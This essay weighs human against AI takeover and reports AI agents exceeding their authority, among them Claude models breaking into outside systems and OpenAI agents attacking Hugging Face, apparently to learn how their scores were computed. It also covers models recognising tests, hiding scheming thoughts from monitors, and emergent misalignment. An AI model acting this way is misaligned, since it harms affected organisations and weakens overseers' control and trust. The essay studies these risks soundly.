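The best reason to expect human values to converge is that many moral disagreements seem to depend on factual mistakes. An inquisitor who burns a heretic to save a hundred souls from hell may care about people as much as his critics do, but disagree with them about what happens after death. Someone who supports persecuting a minority may believe its members are plotting to destroy his country. If a superintelligence could convince both men that these beliefs were false, they would lose their reason for cruelty without changing their basic values.

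Curry's theory gives this view some support. It predicts that societies rank the seven norms differently partly because they face different problems. People who live among relatives, for instance, have more use for family loyalty than people who trade with strangers. If the prediction is right, some moral differences reflect circumstances, and people might come to agree if they lived in the same circumstances.

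Better information wouldn't resolve every conflict. Bob and Sally can agree on every fact and still each want the larger share. A sadist usually knows that his victim is in pain, and enjoys it. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer may know exactly what they did and why. A false belief can also be an excuse for existing hatred, and a person who loses that excuse may find another.

Knowledge and wealth have not reliably made people kinder. A commenter on Althaus's essay pointed out that factory farming made meat cheaper but did greater moral harm. Althaus agreed that there is no strong reason to think technological progress improves people's morality, though he hopes it will make it cheaper to treat animals kindly.

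Nobody has measured how much moral disagreement would disappear if everyone knew the facts, but a great deal probably would. Fanatics whose cruelty depends on a false doctrine would probably change the most if they ever accepted the evidence. Correct information is least likely to change people who want others to suffer for its own sake.

### What a human ruler would probably preserve

Almost any human ruler will have grown up in a society that praises looking after children, keeping friends, returning favours and facing danger bravely. He will probably value some of these himself, so the future he creates is likely to contain families, friendships and achievements that people today would recognise. This is an important advantage over a paperclip maximiser, and it doesn't depend on the ruler being especially good.

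But the ruler could honour nearly all of the shared norms while caring only for his own people. Helping family protects his relatives, and loyalty protects his group. Returning favours protects those who can still offer him something, which could be nobody once he commands a superintelligence. Deference to superiors mainly protects the ruler. Fairness would help everyone else most, but the researchers found it least often, and their theory says it produces equal shares only between people of equal power. The treatment of most of his subjects would therefore depend heavily on whom he counted as his own people, and he could change that at any time.

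## What present AI systems show about the values an unaligned one would have

No unaligned superintelligence exists yet, so people who predict its values often argue from existing language models. Davidson takes some comfort from how well these models behave. Others expect a more powerful system to be cold, or to want things that no human would want. Experiments and accidents in 2025 and 2026 give each side some support.

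### Games with money

Researchers have tested language models with the games economists use to measure generosity and trust. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists 15 studies as comparisons of models with people, though its table shows that two had no human data. Most found that the models were fairer or more cooperative than people, or followed game theory more closely.

One of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. It also shared money more equally than people do in the dictator game, where one player alone decides how to split a sum with another. Mei and colleagues compared OpenAI models with 88,595 people who had played similar games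 online. On average, the models were statistically indistinguishable from a randomly chosen person, except that they gave more weight to the other player's interests.

These results come mostly from old models, and newer ones may be less generous. Kitadai and colleagues found that the better a model could reason, the closer its play in the ultimatum game came to the theoretical solution, in which the first player offers almost nothing because the second gains by accepting any amount. People often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

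Something similar may happen in public goods games. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a shared pot and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 20 coins. But a player who contributes 10 coins gets only 5 back from that contribution, so each does better by keeping their coins and taking a share of what the others put in. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites an experiment, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, which found that reasoning models came to free-ride in this way.

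This is a problem for the view that more intelligence will make AI kinder, but it isn't clear evidence of selfishness. Teo thinks models recall the solutions to famous games from textbooks and research papers, so a model that plays the textbook answer may be treating the game as an exam question. The generous answers aren't clear evidence of kindness either, since a model could have learned them from descriptions of how nice people play.

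It's also hard to say how a decent model should act in economic games. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, a 2026 study of social norms in two such games, found that people want a model acting on someone's behalf to be neither stingy nor too generous. A model that gives away half the money may be giving away its user's money. Cooperation between models can also hurt everyone else. Fish and colleagues found that models setting prices in a simulated market kept them above the competitive level.

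One reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* guessed that Claude, Anthropic's model, is probably more altruistic than the median Western person, and that most other models are about the same or a bit worse. However, none of the models has anything at stake in these games. Another reader had asked an older version of Claude whether a more powerful successor would serve as a temporary guardian in a world government. Claude answered that it would be extremely hesitant, would want strong checks on its power and would work to hand that power back. We would hope to hear this, but the model gave up nothing by saying it.

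### What developers report

Developers also test their models for bad behaviour before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at low. The company had raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

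A model can pose a low risk of catastrophe without having good values. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment on several claims. Some are about values, such as that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others are that models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. An AI able to take over the world would have those abilities and would have got past the safeguards, so only the claims about values could help us predict how it would rule.

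The Opus 5.5 results are also mixed. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This fault looks more like excessive obedience than a goal of the model's own, so it would worry someone who fears a cruel controller at least as much as someone who fears an unaligned machine.

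Outside checks on these assessments have been limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the AI evaluation organisation METR, relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi says METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. In a later post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with the same rating for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel.

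*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes more specific criticisms of an earlier assessment. A model may do some reasoning that never appears in the text developers read, and it may recognise tests more often than developers think. Most of the AI evaluators also belonged to the same family as the model they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. These problems make a good result less reassuring, though they don't mean the model is dangerous.

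An example with invented numbers shows how much test recognition matters. Suppose a model is equally likely to be decent or deceptive, and a deceptive model behaves well in tests it recognises and misbehaves in the rest. The model then passes 100 tests. If a deceptive model would recognise 95% of tests, it would have only a 0.6% chance of passing all 100, so we could be more than 99% confident that the model is decent. If it would recognise 99.9%, it would have a 90% chance of passing all 100, and our confidence should rise only from 50% to about 52%. Anthropic lists among the limits of its risk assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

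### Agents that exceeded their authority

A model has something closer to a stake when a rule obstructs its task. In 2026, several AI agents in this position broke into real computer systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. After finding the fourth, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious. We can't use the 481 million total to estimate how often a model would misbehave if it had the chance, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

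The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believed its instructions was like a soldier in a training exercise who doesn't know that the ammunition is live. This makes the incidents much weaker evidence of bad values. Believing in a simulation may also have made the models behave worse, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. An AI that wrongly thought the whole world was a simulation could do terrible damage without any ill will.

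According to thezvi, the critic Nathan Calvin points out that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that interpretation. The original interpretation was too generous, because the error explains why the models could reach real systems but not what they would have done if they had realised the systems were real.

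Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes further cases from the company's tests and its own everyday use of Claude. Agents got round limits on what they could access or took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. Some of them may have come from ordinary work, so the agents' belief that they were in a simulation might not explain them all. An agent that ignores a small restriction to finish a job behaves much like an overeager employee.

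The most serious known case involved OpenAI's agents. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated during a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test calculated their scores. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

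These incidents are evidence that present training doesn't reliably make AI respect limits. They are weaker evidence that the agents wished anyone harm. Davidson's argument depends on that distinction, because he thinks an AI could disregard limits and still have fairly good values. But an agent that wishes no one harm still isn't decent if it cares more about its score than about the people it affects.

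### Learned malice and odd preferences

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

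The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but in this version the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model didn't become malicious in general, so the code alone wasn't the cause. A plausible explanation is that the first model learned to play the sort of character who would secretly harm a user, since human writing contains many such characters.

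This weakens one of the best arguments for preferring an AI to a human tyrant, which is that an AI would have no motive for cruelty. Human text contains a great deal about revenge and sadism, and careless training can bring these out in a model trained on it. But the model in the experiment still answered most questions normally, and cruel words in a chat are very different from a stable desire to make people suffer. The experiment makes deliberate cruelty by an AI easier to imagine, but it doesn't establish how likely that is.

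Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that developers had not intended to teach. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then scored the outcomes to best explain each model's choices. A consistent model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Larger models were more consistent in this way, which suggests that their answers were less random. Some of the preferences were ugly, with models placing different values on the lives of people from different countries and in some cases valuing themselves above certain humans.

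These preferences are easy to understand, since plenty of people value some nationalities above others and nearly everyone gives their own life special weight. The results therefore suggest flawed versions of human attitudes more than alien ones. But forcing a model to choose between two outcomes can make a trivial difference look like a conviction, and consistent survey answers may not predict what an agent does.

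### The case for ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks today's models are a poor guide to what an unaligned superintelligence would value. In his essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), discussed in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he predicts that a superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever this helps it, and won't care who dies, unless someone invents a way to prevent this. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he accepts that Claude's apparent niceness is some evidence about current language models, but doesn't extend that evidence to future AI.

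Byrnes notes that an AI able to run innovative companies for years can't be choosing its actions at random. He thinks only two methods could explain how it finds the right ones. The first is imitation of people, which he credits with nearly all of a language model's abilities and its mostly decent behaviour. The second is consequentialism, which here means wanting a particular outcome and searching for actions that will bring it about.

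In his view, that kind of search makes even a harmless goal dangerous. An AI whose goal is for people to be happy will look for the surest way to achieve it, which might be to drug them by force. If its developers penalise lying, it will learn to avoid getting caught.

The argument also depends on the claim that imitation can't produce a superintelligence. Byrnes points out that people invented language, science and industry without anyone to copy. He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a virtual world for thousands of years and checking whether they have made comparable progress. To do so, they would have to decide which of their new ideas to keep. He thinks they would need some objective for judging whether an idea works, since otherwise their errors would pile up. After enough centuries, nearly everything they knew would come from pursuing that objective rather than from human writing.

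One reader suggested that developers could keep training the AI's character while it learned. If kindness training made up 5% of every round, for instance, its share would not shrink as training went on. The reader thought this approach was more than 50% likely to produce nice AIs, but was more nervous about superintelligence.

Byrnes replied in the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that the share isn't enough. Character training works today because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually keep that promise. If a lie followed every such promise in the training text, the same training would teach a model to lie. He expects a model that has moved far from human text to lose the associations that make the training work. A separate AI judge that never changed would avoid this problem, but the learning AI might find ways to fool it.

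A better objection is that people pursue goals, and built a civilisation by doing so, yet most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave them social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI something equivalent. He thinks a solution probably exists and is looking for one himself. His argument therefore shows only that a powerful AI will be ruthless if developers don't find one.

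Another reader thought the solution might be less mysterious. Our ancestors needed other people to see them as good allies, and the reader argued that sincerely caring about your friends is easier than faking it for a lifetime. Developers could apply the same pressure to AI. Byrnes doubts that faking would be hard for a superintelligence, so he expects training either to favour scheming AIs over honest ones or to favour neither. He also expects that if developers punished an AI for the scheming thoughts they detected, it would learn to hide such thoughts.

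Byrnes has identified a real gap in the evidence from chatbots, but he is more confident in his conclusion than his argument justifies. He rules out other methods mainly because he hasn't heard of any, and neither side of the dispute about continual learning can describe in detail the kind of system in question. One reader complained that he was worrying about something he had defined to be worrying. That is unfair to an argument about future technology, but it explains why good behaviour by current models barely affects his forecast. The host of the interview had been surprised that a recent version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was so capable yet still friendly and willing to accept correction.

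Even if Byrnes is right, his superintelligence would be indifferent to people, not sadistic. He also notes that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies isn't a ruthless sociopath, and he agrees that an AI could avoid that description and still treat humans cruelly. A more human-like AI could therefore be worse for its victims than a cold one. (How much a near miss should worry us is a separate question.)

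### Telling alien goals from human flaws

The two possibilities predict different things, although few of the predictions are easy to test.

| What to look for | Alien or purely calculating goals | Flawed but human-like goals |
|---|---|---|
| Bad training in one area | Failures elsewhere have no familiar pattern | Familiar vices appear together |
| More training on results, less influence from human text | Kindness fades | Kindness survives, along with human faults |
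| A chance to gain by breaking a rule unseen | The AI breaks it whenever this pays | The AI sometimes holds back even though it would gain |
| A plain description of the AI's goal | It stops predicting behaviour in new situations | It keeps predicting behaviour fairly well |

The experiment with insecure code supports the right-hand column, because the model became a recognisable villain. The results from the games are more ambiguous. They would support the middle column if stronger reasoning made models less cooperative even in games they don't recognise from a textbook. Researchers could test this by changing the story and the payoffs so that no published solution fits.

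Byrnes has said he would "definitely" be confused if a company trained a capable AI entirely by rewarding results, with no human text, and it turned out not to be psychopathic. He would probably be confused if reward training changed a model's written reasoning so much that it no longer resembled any language, and the model still wasn't psychopathic. These cases are useful tests of whether a model can be decent without copying people, whereas both sides would expect a chatbot trained mostly on human writing to be friendly.

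The third row is the hardest to test, since an AI that knows someone is checking has a reason to hold back. The 2026 incidents come closest to a test, but the agents' apparent interest in their scores fits either column. Students cheat in exams for the same reason, and so would a machine that cared only about its score. It would help to know whether an agent stops when it learns that real people will be harmed and that stopping will lower its score. If it stops only when it expects someone to find out, the cold interpretation becomes much more likely.

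Even a good result would apply only to the model researchers tested. Anthropic warns in its risk report that models' tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow. An AI that took over would also be one that training had failed to make respect limits, so the average chatbot is a poor example of such a system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are probably a better example, and METR's account of their motives suggests that they were fixated on a score more than they wanted to hurt anyone.

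## How outcomes vary with who is in control

Human controllers, from a dictator to a voting public, may differ in how good their futures would be on average and in spread, meaning how far their best and worst futures lie from that average.

In a simple model, each person ruling alone would create a future with a certain score, and these scores have a standard deviation of 1. A group's future scores the average of what its members would have scored alone. If the members' scores are independent, the standard deviation is 1/√9, or one third, for a group of nine and 1/10,000 for an electorate of 100 million. The expected score is the same for a group of any size. Adding people therefore makes both terrible and superb futures much less likely.

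Members of a real group are rarely independent. If half of the variance comes from shared influences, such as a religion or years of the same propaganda, a group of nine has a standard deviation of 0.75, and adding more members can't bring it below 0.71.

The average outcome changes only if the people in control are different or want different things. A lone ruler may be worse than a random citizen, because ruthless people try harder to gain power. An electorate may be better than a random citizen, because many of the people who would suffer from a bad decision can vote against it. A state can resemble a lone ruler if its officials always obey one person, however many officials there are, or an electorate if a court can refuse that person's orders.

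### Leaders who died in office

Economists have tested whether individual leaders matter more when nobody can restrain them. Countries often change leaders because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth may be the cause of a new leader rather than the effect. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such a death has little to do with the economy. It compares growth in the five years before and after each death, using the 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times.

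Jones and Olken tested whether national leaders affect economic growth by studying 57 who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Growth changed more after these deaths than would be expected by chance. In Mozambique, income per person shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. Across all 57 cases, Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Raising growth from 2% to 3.5% a year means an economy doubles in twenty years instead of growing by about half.

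The estimate for autocrats alone was 2.1 points, and deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was much stronger where there was no legislature and disappeared where there were political parties.

On average, growth hardly changed after a leader's death, because about as many successors were worse as were better. The study is therefore evidence that unchecked rulers vary more, not that they are worse on average. The change in growth also didn't depend on how long the dead leader had ruled. This doesn't support the idea that power slowly corrupts people, or Herd's idea that it improves them, at least in how they affect the economy.

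In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) tested whether leaders affect economic growth by shuffling the order in which each country's leaders served, while keeping the length of each one's rule. If leaders matter, the real order should fit changes in growth better than a shuffled one. The real order fit better than all but 3 of 1,000 shuffles, and they estimate that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. The evidence was strong in countries that had switched between democracy and autocracy, borderline in permanent autocracies and absent in permanent democracies.

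Berry and Fowler point out that a good leader might matter just as much in a democracy as in an autocracy. Elections may pick leaders of similar quality, so that replacing one with another changes little. Anyone choosing who should control a superintelligence needs to know whether democracies limit their leaders or only choose them well. A bad leader who wins an election can do limited harm if courts and parliaments constrain them, but could otherwise do as much harm as any autocrat.

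Studies of modern leaders have to infer a leader's quality from the growth they are trying to explain. *History's Masters*, by Ottinger and Voigtländer, avoids this problem by studying 339 European monarchs who ruled between about 1000 and 1800. Monarchs inherited their thrones regardless of ability, and centuries of marriage between relatives had made some of them much less able than others. Carlos II of Spain, for example, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. The study uses inbreeding to isolate the effect of a monarch's ability. Where nobody could restrain the monarch, one standard deviation more ability added about 14% to the state's territory and 16% to its urban population during the reign. Ability made almost no difference where a parliament or other body placed substantial limits on the monarch. In England, the link between the monarch's ability and the state's success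 vanished after 1600, as Parliament grew stronger.

In *Leader Value Added*, William Easterly and Steven Pennings (2020) report more variation between leaders in autocracies than in democracies, as Jones and Olken did, although Berry and Fowler say they found at least as much in democracies. They add that growth in autocracies is so erratic that it is hard to say which autocrats were responsible for it. They could distinguish a leader's effect on growth from zero for only about 45 of the roughly 650 leaders who had ruled for at least three years. The average growth rate during a leader's time in office was almost useless as a guide to the leader's contribution. If we can't identify good rulers from decades of growth figures, we should be wary of proposals to entrust a superintelligence to one person with an impressive record.

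### What growth figures leave out

Economic growth is a narrow measure of how well someone rules. Easterly and Pennings note that many of history's "Great Men" are almost as famous for tyranny as for their economic achievements. A monarch who gained territory usually took it from a neighbour, so his success may not have benefited Europe as a whole. Jones and Olken also found no change in war after leaders died, but wars were too rare for the test to be informative. Sadistic rulers are probably rare too, and a sample of 57 leaders could easily contain none.

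These studies may also measure competence more than motives. In an analysis they call exploratory, Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that about three quarters of the effect of inbreeding came through a monarch's cognitive ability. Rulers who followed a superintelligence's advice would differ much less in competence but would still want different things.

However, Jones and Olken found that leaders had no effect on growth in the poorest countries. They speculate that states there may be too weak for a leader to change much. If machines carried out a ruler's orders perfectly, he would have the strongest state in history, so his aims could matter far more than any past ruler's did. We can't estimate how much more from growth figures. Checks on a ruler made his personal qualities less important in both medieval kingdoms and modern states, so this finding is the most likely to apply to a ruler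 who controls a superintelligence.

### Voting and dividing

Several people can share control by voting on what a superintelligence does or by dividing the world's resources between them, and these arrangements protect against different risks. Suppose each possible ruler has a 10% chance of being malevolent, independently of the others. If three of them vote, the chance that at least two are malevolent and form a majority is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With nine voters, at least five would have to be malevolent, and the chance falls to about 0.09%.

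If the nine divide the world's resources equally, each can do as he likes with his share. The chance that all nine are decent is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so there is about a 61% chance that at least one share goes to a malevolent owner.

| Arrangement | Chance that malevolent people control everything | Chance that they control anything | Share they control on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 10% | 10% | 10% |
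| Three rulers, majority vote | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Nine rulers, majority vote | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Nine rulers, equal shares | one in a billion | 61% | 10% |
| Nine rulers chosen by one faction, majority vote | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last column shows why dividing the world is less safe than it looks. Division almost rules out a world that belongs entirely to malevolent people, but on average they own the same share as they would under a single ruler. Someone who mainly wants some decent place to survive should therefore prefer nine shares to one ruler, but someone who wants to minimise total suffering has no reason to prefer them if each owner causes suffering in proportion to what he owns.

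The bottom row assumes that one faction picks all nine rulers and picks people like itself. The chance that all nine are malevolent is then 10%, and voting does not reduce it. If there is a 20% chance that a faction controls the selection, the overall risk for nine voters is about 2%, nearly all of it from the faction. Adding ninety more voters would barely reduce this risk, but making it harder for a faction to control the selection could reduce it a lot.

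A stricter rule would give every member a veto. All nine would then have to be malevolent before the group could agree to something monstrous, but there would be a 61% chance of having at least one malevolent member, who could block anything good. Which rule is better depends on what happens when the group does nothing. Deadlock is tolerable if people are already living well, but not if a plague is spreading.

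### Who really gives the orders

A vote protects people only if the superintelligence obeys the result. *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), the last essay in MacAskill's series, warns that developers could make AI systems loyal to individual leaders instead of institutions, or give them secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A nine-member council is a dictatorship if its AI secretly obeys the chairman.

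The essay also argues that whoever builds the first superintelligence could become something like a world government without planning to. The builders must decide whom the AI obeys, and the obvious choice is their own governing board. If AI soon does nearly all the world's work, that board will determine what happens next, even if it decides to hand power back. Forethought therefore prefers that the builder be a group of countries, or a single country where power is widely spread. It suggests buying military AI from several suppliers, having several branches of government oversee it, and requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make essential contributions to the chip supply, which gives them bargaining power while superintelligence is being built.

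For now, companies are the most likely to build superintelligence. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how one of them, Anthropic, wants its AI to behave. It lists a global takeover among the outcomes Anthropic would consider most catastrophic, whether by AIs whose goals are contrary to humanity's or by people, including Anthropic's employees or Anthropic itself, who use AI to "illegitimately and non-collaboratively seize power." It doesn't say which of the two would be worse.

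The constitution's first priority for Claude is to avoid undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. This favours human control while AI is under development, but it is a rule for an AI whose values nobody can yet verify, so it doesn't imply that Anthropic thinks any human ruler would be better than any unaligned machine. The words "illegitimately" and "non-collaboratively" also leave room for people to gain great power by lawful and cooperative means, roughly as an elected government does.

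*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on the document, objects that it isn't really a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it with no separation of powers, and could rewrite it tomorrow. This is weak protection by the standard of the studies of leaders. The monarchs whose abilities stopped affecting outcomes were restrained by people who could refuse them, while a company's promise to restrain itself depends on the company still wanting to keep it.

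### Majority rule

The best argument for democratic control is that it removes extreme rulers. If 1% of voters are sadists, they will lose every vote on whether to torture people. An electorate also contains many of its own potential victims, who don't need to rely on anyone else's kindness. Democracies have committed very little of the mass killing since 1800.

Voting removes only rare vices, though, and strengthens common ones. If any given person has a 60% chance of supporting the persecution of some minority, a single ruler chosen at random would persecute it 60% of the time, a majority vote among three people would do so 65% of the time, and a majority vote among nine 73% of the time. A large electorate of such people would almost certainly persecute it, so a minority that most people despise would be safer with a ruler picked by lottery.

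A majority can also harm a minority for gain. A policy that gives 60 people one unit of benefit each and takes ten units from each of the other 40 does far more harm than good, but it passes if everyone votes for their own interests. Abundance should reduce conflicts of this kind, as Herd argues it would under single rulers, but it would do much less to protect a minority that the majority wants to convert or punish.

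Constitutions and courts exist partly to stop majorities from mistreating minorities. They work by taking some decisions away from voters, so the safest kind of democratic control may be one in which the electorate can't order the superintelligence to do certain things. But someone has to choose which orders to forbid, and a majority that already hates a group may not forbid orders to harm it.

Many of those affected would have no vote. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if American voters controlled a superintelligence, the other 96% would be ruled by a foreign electorate. Animals can't vote, and neither can people who haven't been born. Digital minds might get the vote, but their owners would have a strong reason to oppose it. If most of the beings who will ever live are digital, a human electorate would be a small minority ruling over the rest.

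Electorates also usually choose leaders rather than vote on individual policies, and they can choose a strongman. Hitler led the largest party in parliament when he became chancellor in 1933, and he dismantled German democracy within months. Once a strongman has removed the checks on his power, the outcome again depends on one man rather than on the public's moderate average view.

Forethought thinks that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once governments no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. The good record of democracies comes entirely from governments that still needed their citizens' work, so it may be a poor guide to governments that don't. Forethought suggests giving ordinary citizens superintelligent advisers too, to help them work out how to keep their share of power. These advisers might help citizens notice a threat to democracy early, but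 advice alone wouldn't replace the strikes and mutinies that once gave governments a reason to listen.

### What the operator wants

Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches AI governance, argued in an essay that even a well-meaning controller could waste most of what a superintelligence makes possible. He reasoned that an aligned AI is only as good as what its operator wants, and that hardly anybody wants what would be best. He has since marked the essay as no longer endorsed.

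He imagined offering humanity's present leaders a bargain. Civilisation on Earth would last for ten billion years, and almost everyone's life would be better than the best life anyone has lived so far, but people would never use anything outside the solar system. He thought that today's elites, or almost any other group, would overwhelmingly accept. Wiser versions of the same people might consider the bargain the greatest catastrophe ever, because it gives up every other star in the universe. He concluded that whether Google, the United States or North Korea reached superintelligence first made little difference to the chance of the best outcomes.

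This startling conclusion depends on counting only near-perfect futures as successes. Even this paradise on Earth would be only a Conscious Meh on Soares and Bensinger's scale, because it falls far short of filling reachable space with fairly happy lives. That would put it in the same range of value as the paperclip maximiser's universe.

One reader of the essay doubted that people would settle for the bargain, because most visions of humanity's future involve going into space. This is a fair objection to the example, but the general point still holds, because people could colonize a billion stars and still use them for something they would regret if they understood it better.

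Different types of controller could fail in different ways. A benevolent ruler might commit everyone to a plan with an unnoticed flaw, or give an order in anger and regret it a week later. A committee that had to meet twice would have time to reconsider. A state might follow a badly written set of rules that nobody in it still liked, or fail to agree on anything. An electorate might vote on how to use the galaxies before anyone had explained the options. To address this, Stein-Perlman proposed that the controllers hand the final decision to a long and careful process of reflection, but they would have to want to do so.

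### Bargaining for a narrow target

MacAskill agrees that a near-best future is a narrow target. He defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and calls a future near-best if it has at least 90% of that value and mostly great if it has at least 50%. In one illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and AI takeover, but the future that follows is 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% of 90%, or 72%.

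If these numbers are roughly right, it matters much more which humans are in control, and what they want, than whether humans are in control at all. But the illustration assumes that an AI takeover leaves a future worth about zero, which Davidson and Barnett would dispute. It also leaves out futures worse than nothing, where a cruel controller would do the most damage.

MacAskill thinks there are two ways to achieve what is good. Most people might come to agree on what it is and aim for it, or only some people might aim for it and strike a deal with everyone else. He compares this to a ship searching for a small island, where the crew can send out boats and not everyone on board has to land.

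Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies within reach and nine controllers. Eight care only about what happens in our own galaxy. The ninth thinks every galaxy matters equally. Suppose also that she is right.

- If a lottery makes one of them sole ruler, there is a one-in-nine chance that it picks her and all the galaxies are put to good use, so the expected value is about 11% of what is possible.
- If the nine vote and the other eight can't be bothered with distant galaxies, the future gets about 0.1%.
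- If they divide every galaxy equally and never trade, she uses her ninth well and the others leave most of theirs idle, which again gives about 11%.
- If they can trade, she gives the others her share of our galaxy in return for their shares of the other 999, and the future gets close to 100%.

If nine people share control and one of them wants something the other eight don't care about, she can trade for it. The others lose nothing they care about, so she doesn't need their goodwill, but she does need something to offer. Under a single ruler she would have to beg, and under a simple majority vote the other eight could ignore her. The strongest argument for dividing power is that it lets people who care about unusual things get them from people who don't, while giving up little in return.

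The trade works so well because the nine want different galaxies. If she and another controller both wanted the distant ones, for purposes that had nothing in common, they might have to split them. Each would then get about half of what she considered possible, which is the lower limit of what counts as a mostly great future. If nobody wanted to use the distant galaxies for anything good, trading would not help.

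Powerful people also have to prefer a deal to a fight. Forethought argues that the United States should prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. This is convincing for a country that mainly wants security and prosperity, since a small fraction of the pie would provide both. A fanatic who can't accept unbelievers controlling any part of the universe would take the gamble. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse see no reason to think that people with the right moral views would be more likely to win a conflict decided by force.

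Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. A malevolent owner of one share could threaten to fill it with suffering unless the others met his demands. Giving in would show everyone else that threats work, but if they refused, he might do it. A single ruler would have no rivals to blackmail him. Stein-Perlman was more pessimistic about divided power than about a single controller, partly because each of several powerful people could fail in all the ways that one could, and they could also fight or misjudge each other's threats.

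The nine could reduce this danger by combining the two arrangements. They could first vote to ban a few things everywhere, such as torture, and have the superintelligence enforce the ban on every share. They could then divide the rest and trade freely. If each member's chance of being malevolent is independent of the others', there is a 0.09% chance that a malevolent majority would block the ban. Without the ban, there is a 61% chance that at least one member would own a share and want to do something the ban would have forbidden. However, enforcing the ban everywhere requires a strong central power, which a later majority could just as easily use to persecute heretics.

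## Whether human control would last

Who first controls a superintelligence could matter less than what happens afterward. Control might pass to a long series of people, some of them cruel, or a single ruler or doctrine might dominate for millions of years. People might also keep giving orders long after AI systems had begun to make nearly all the important decisions.

### Fifty handovers

Suppose each change of ruler brings a 2% chance of a disastrous successor. Over fifty changes, the chance of at least one disastrous successor is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

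But successors also replace bad rulers. If a ruler's character has nothing to do with his predecessor's, only 2% of reigns will be disastrous in the long run. If a disastrous ruler has a 50% chance of being followed by another disastrous ruler, perhaps because he picks his own heir, the figure is about 4%. A long line of rulers will almost certainly include some disastrous ones, but most reigns will be tolerable. How bad this is depends on whether a disastrous ruler can do something his successors can't undo, such as killing most of humanity, or can prevent anyone from succeeding him.

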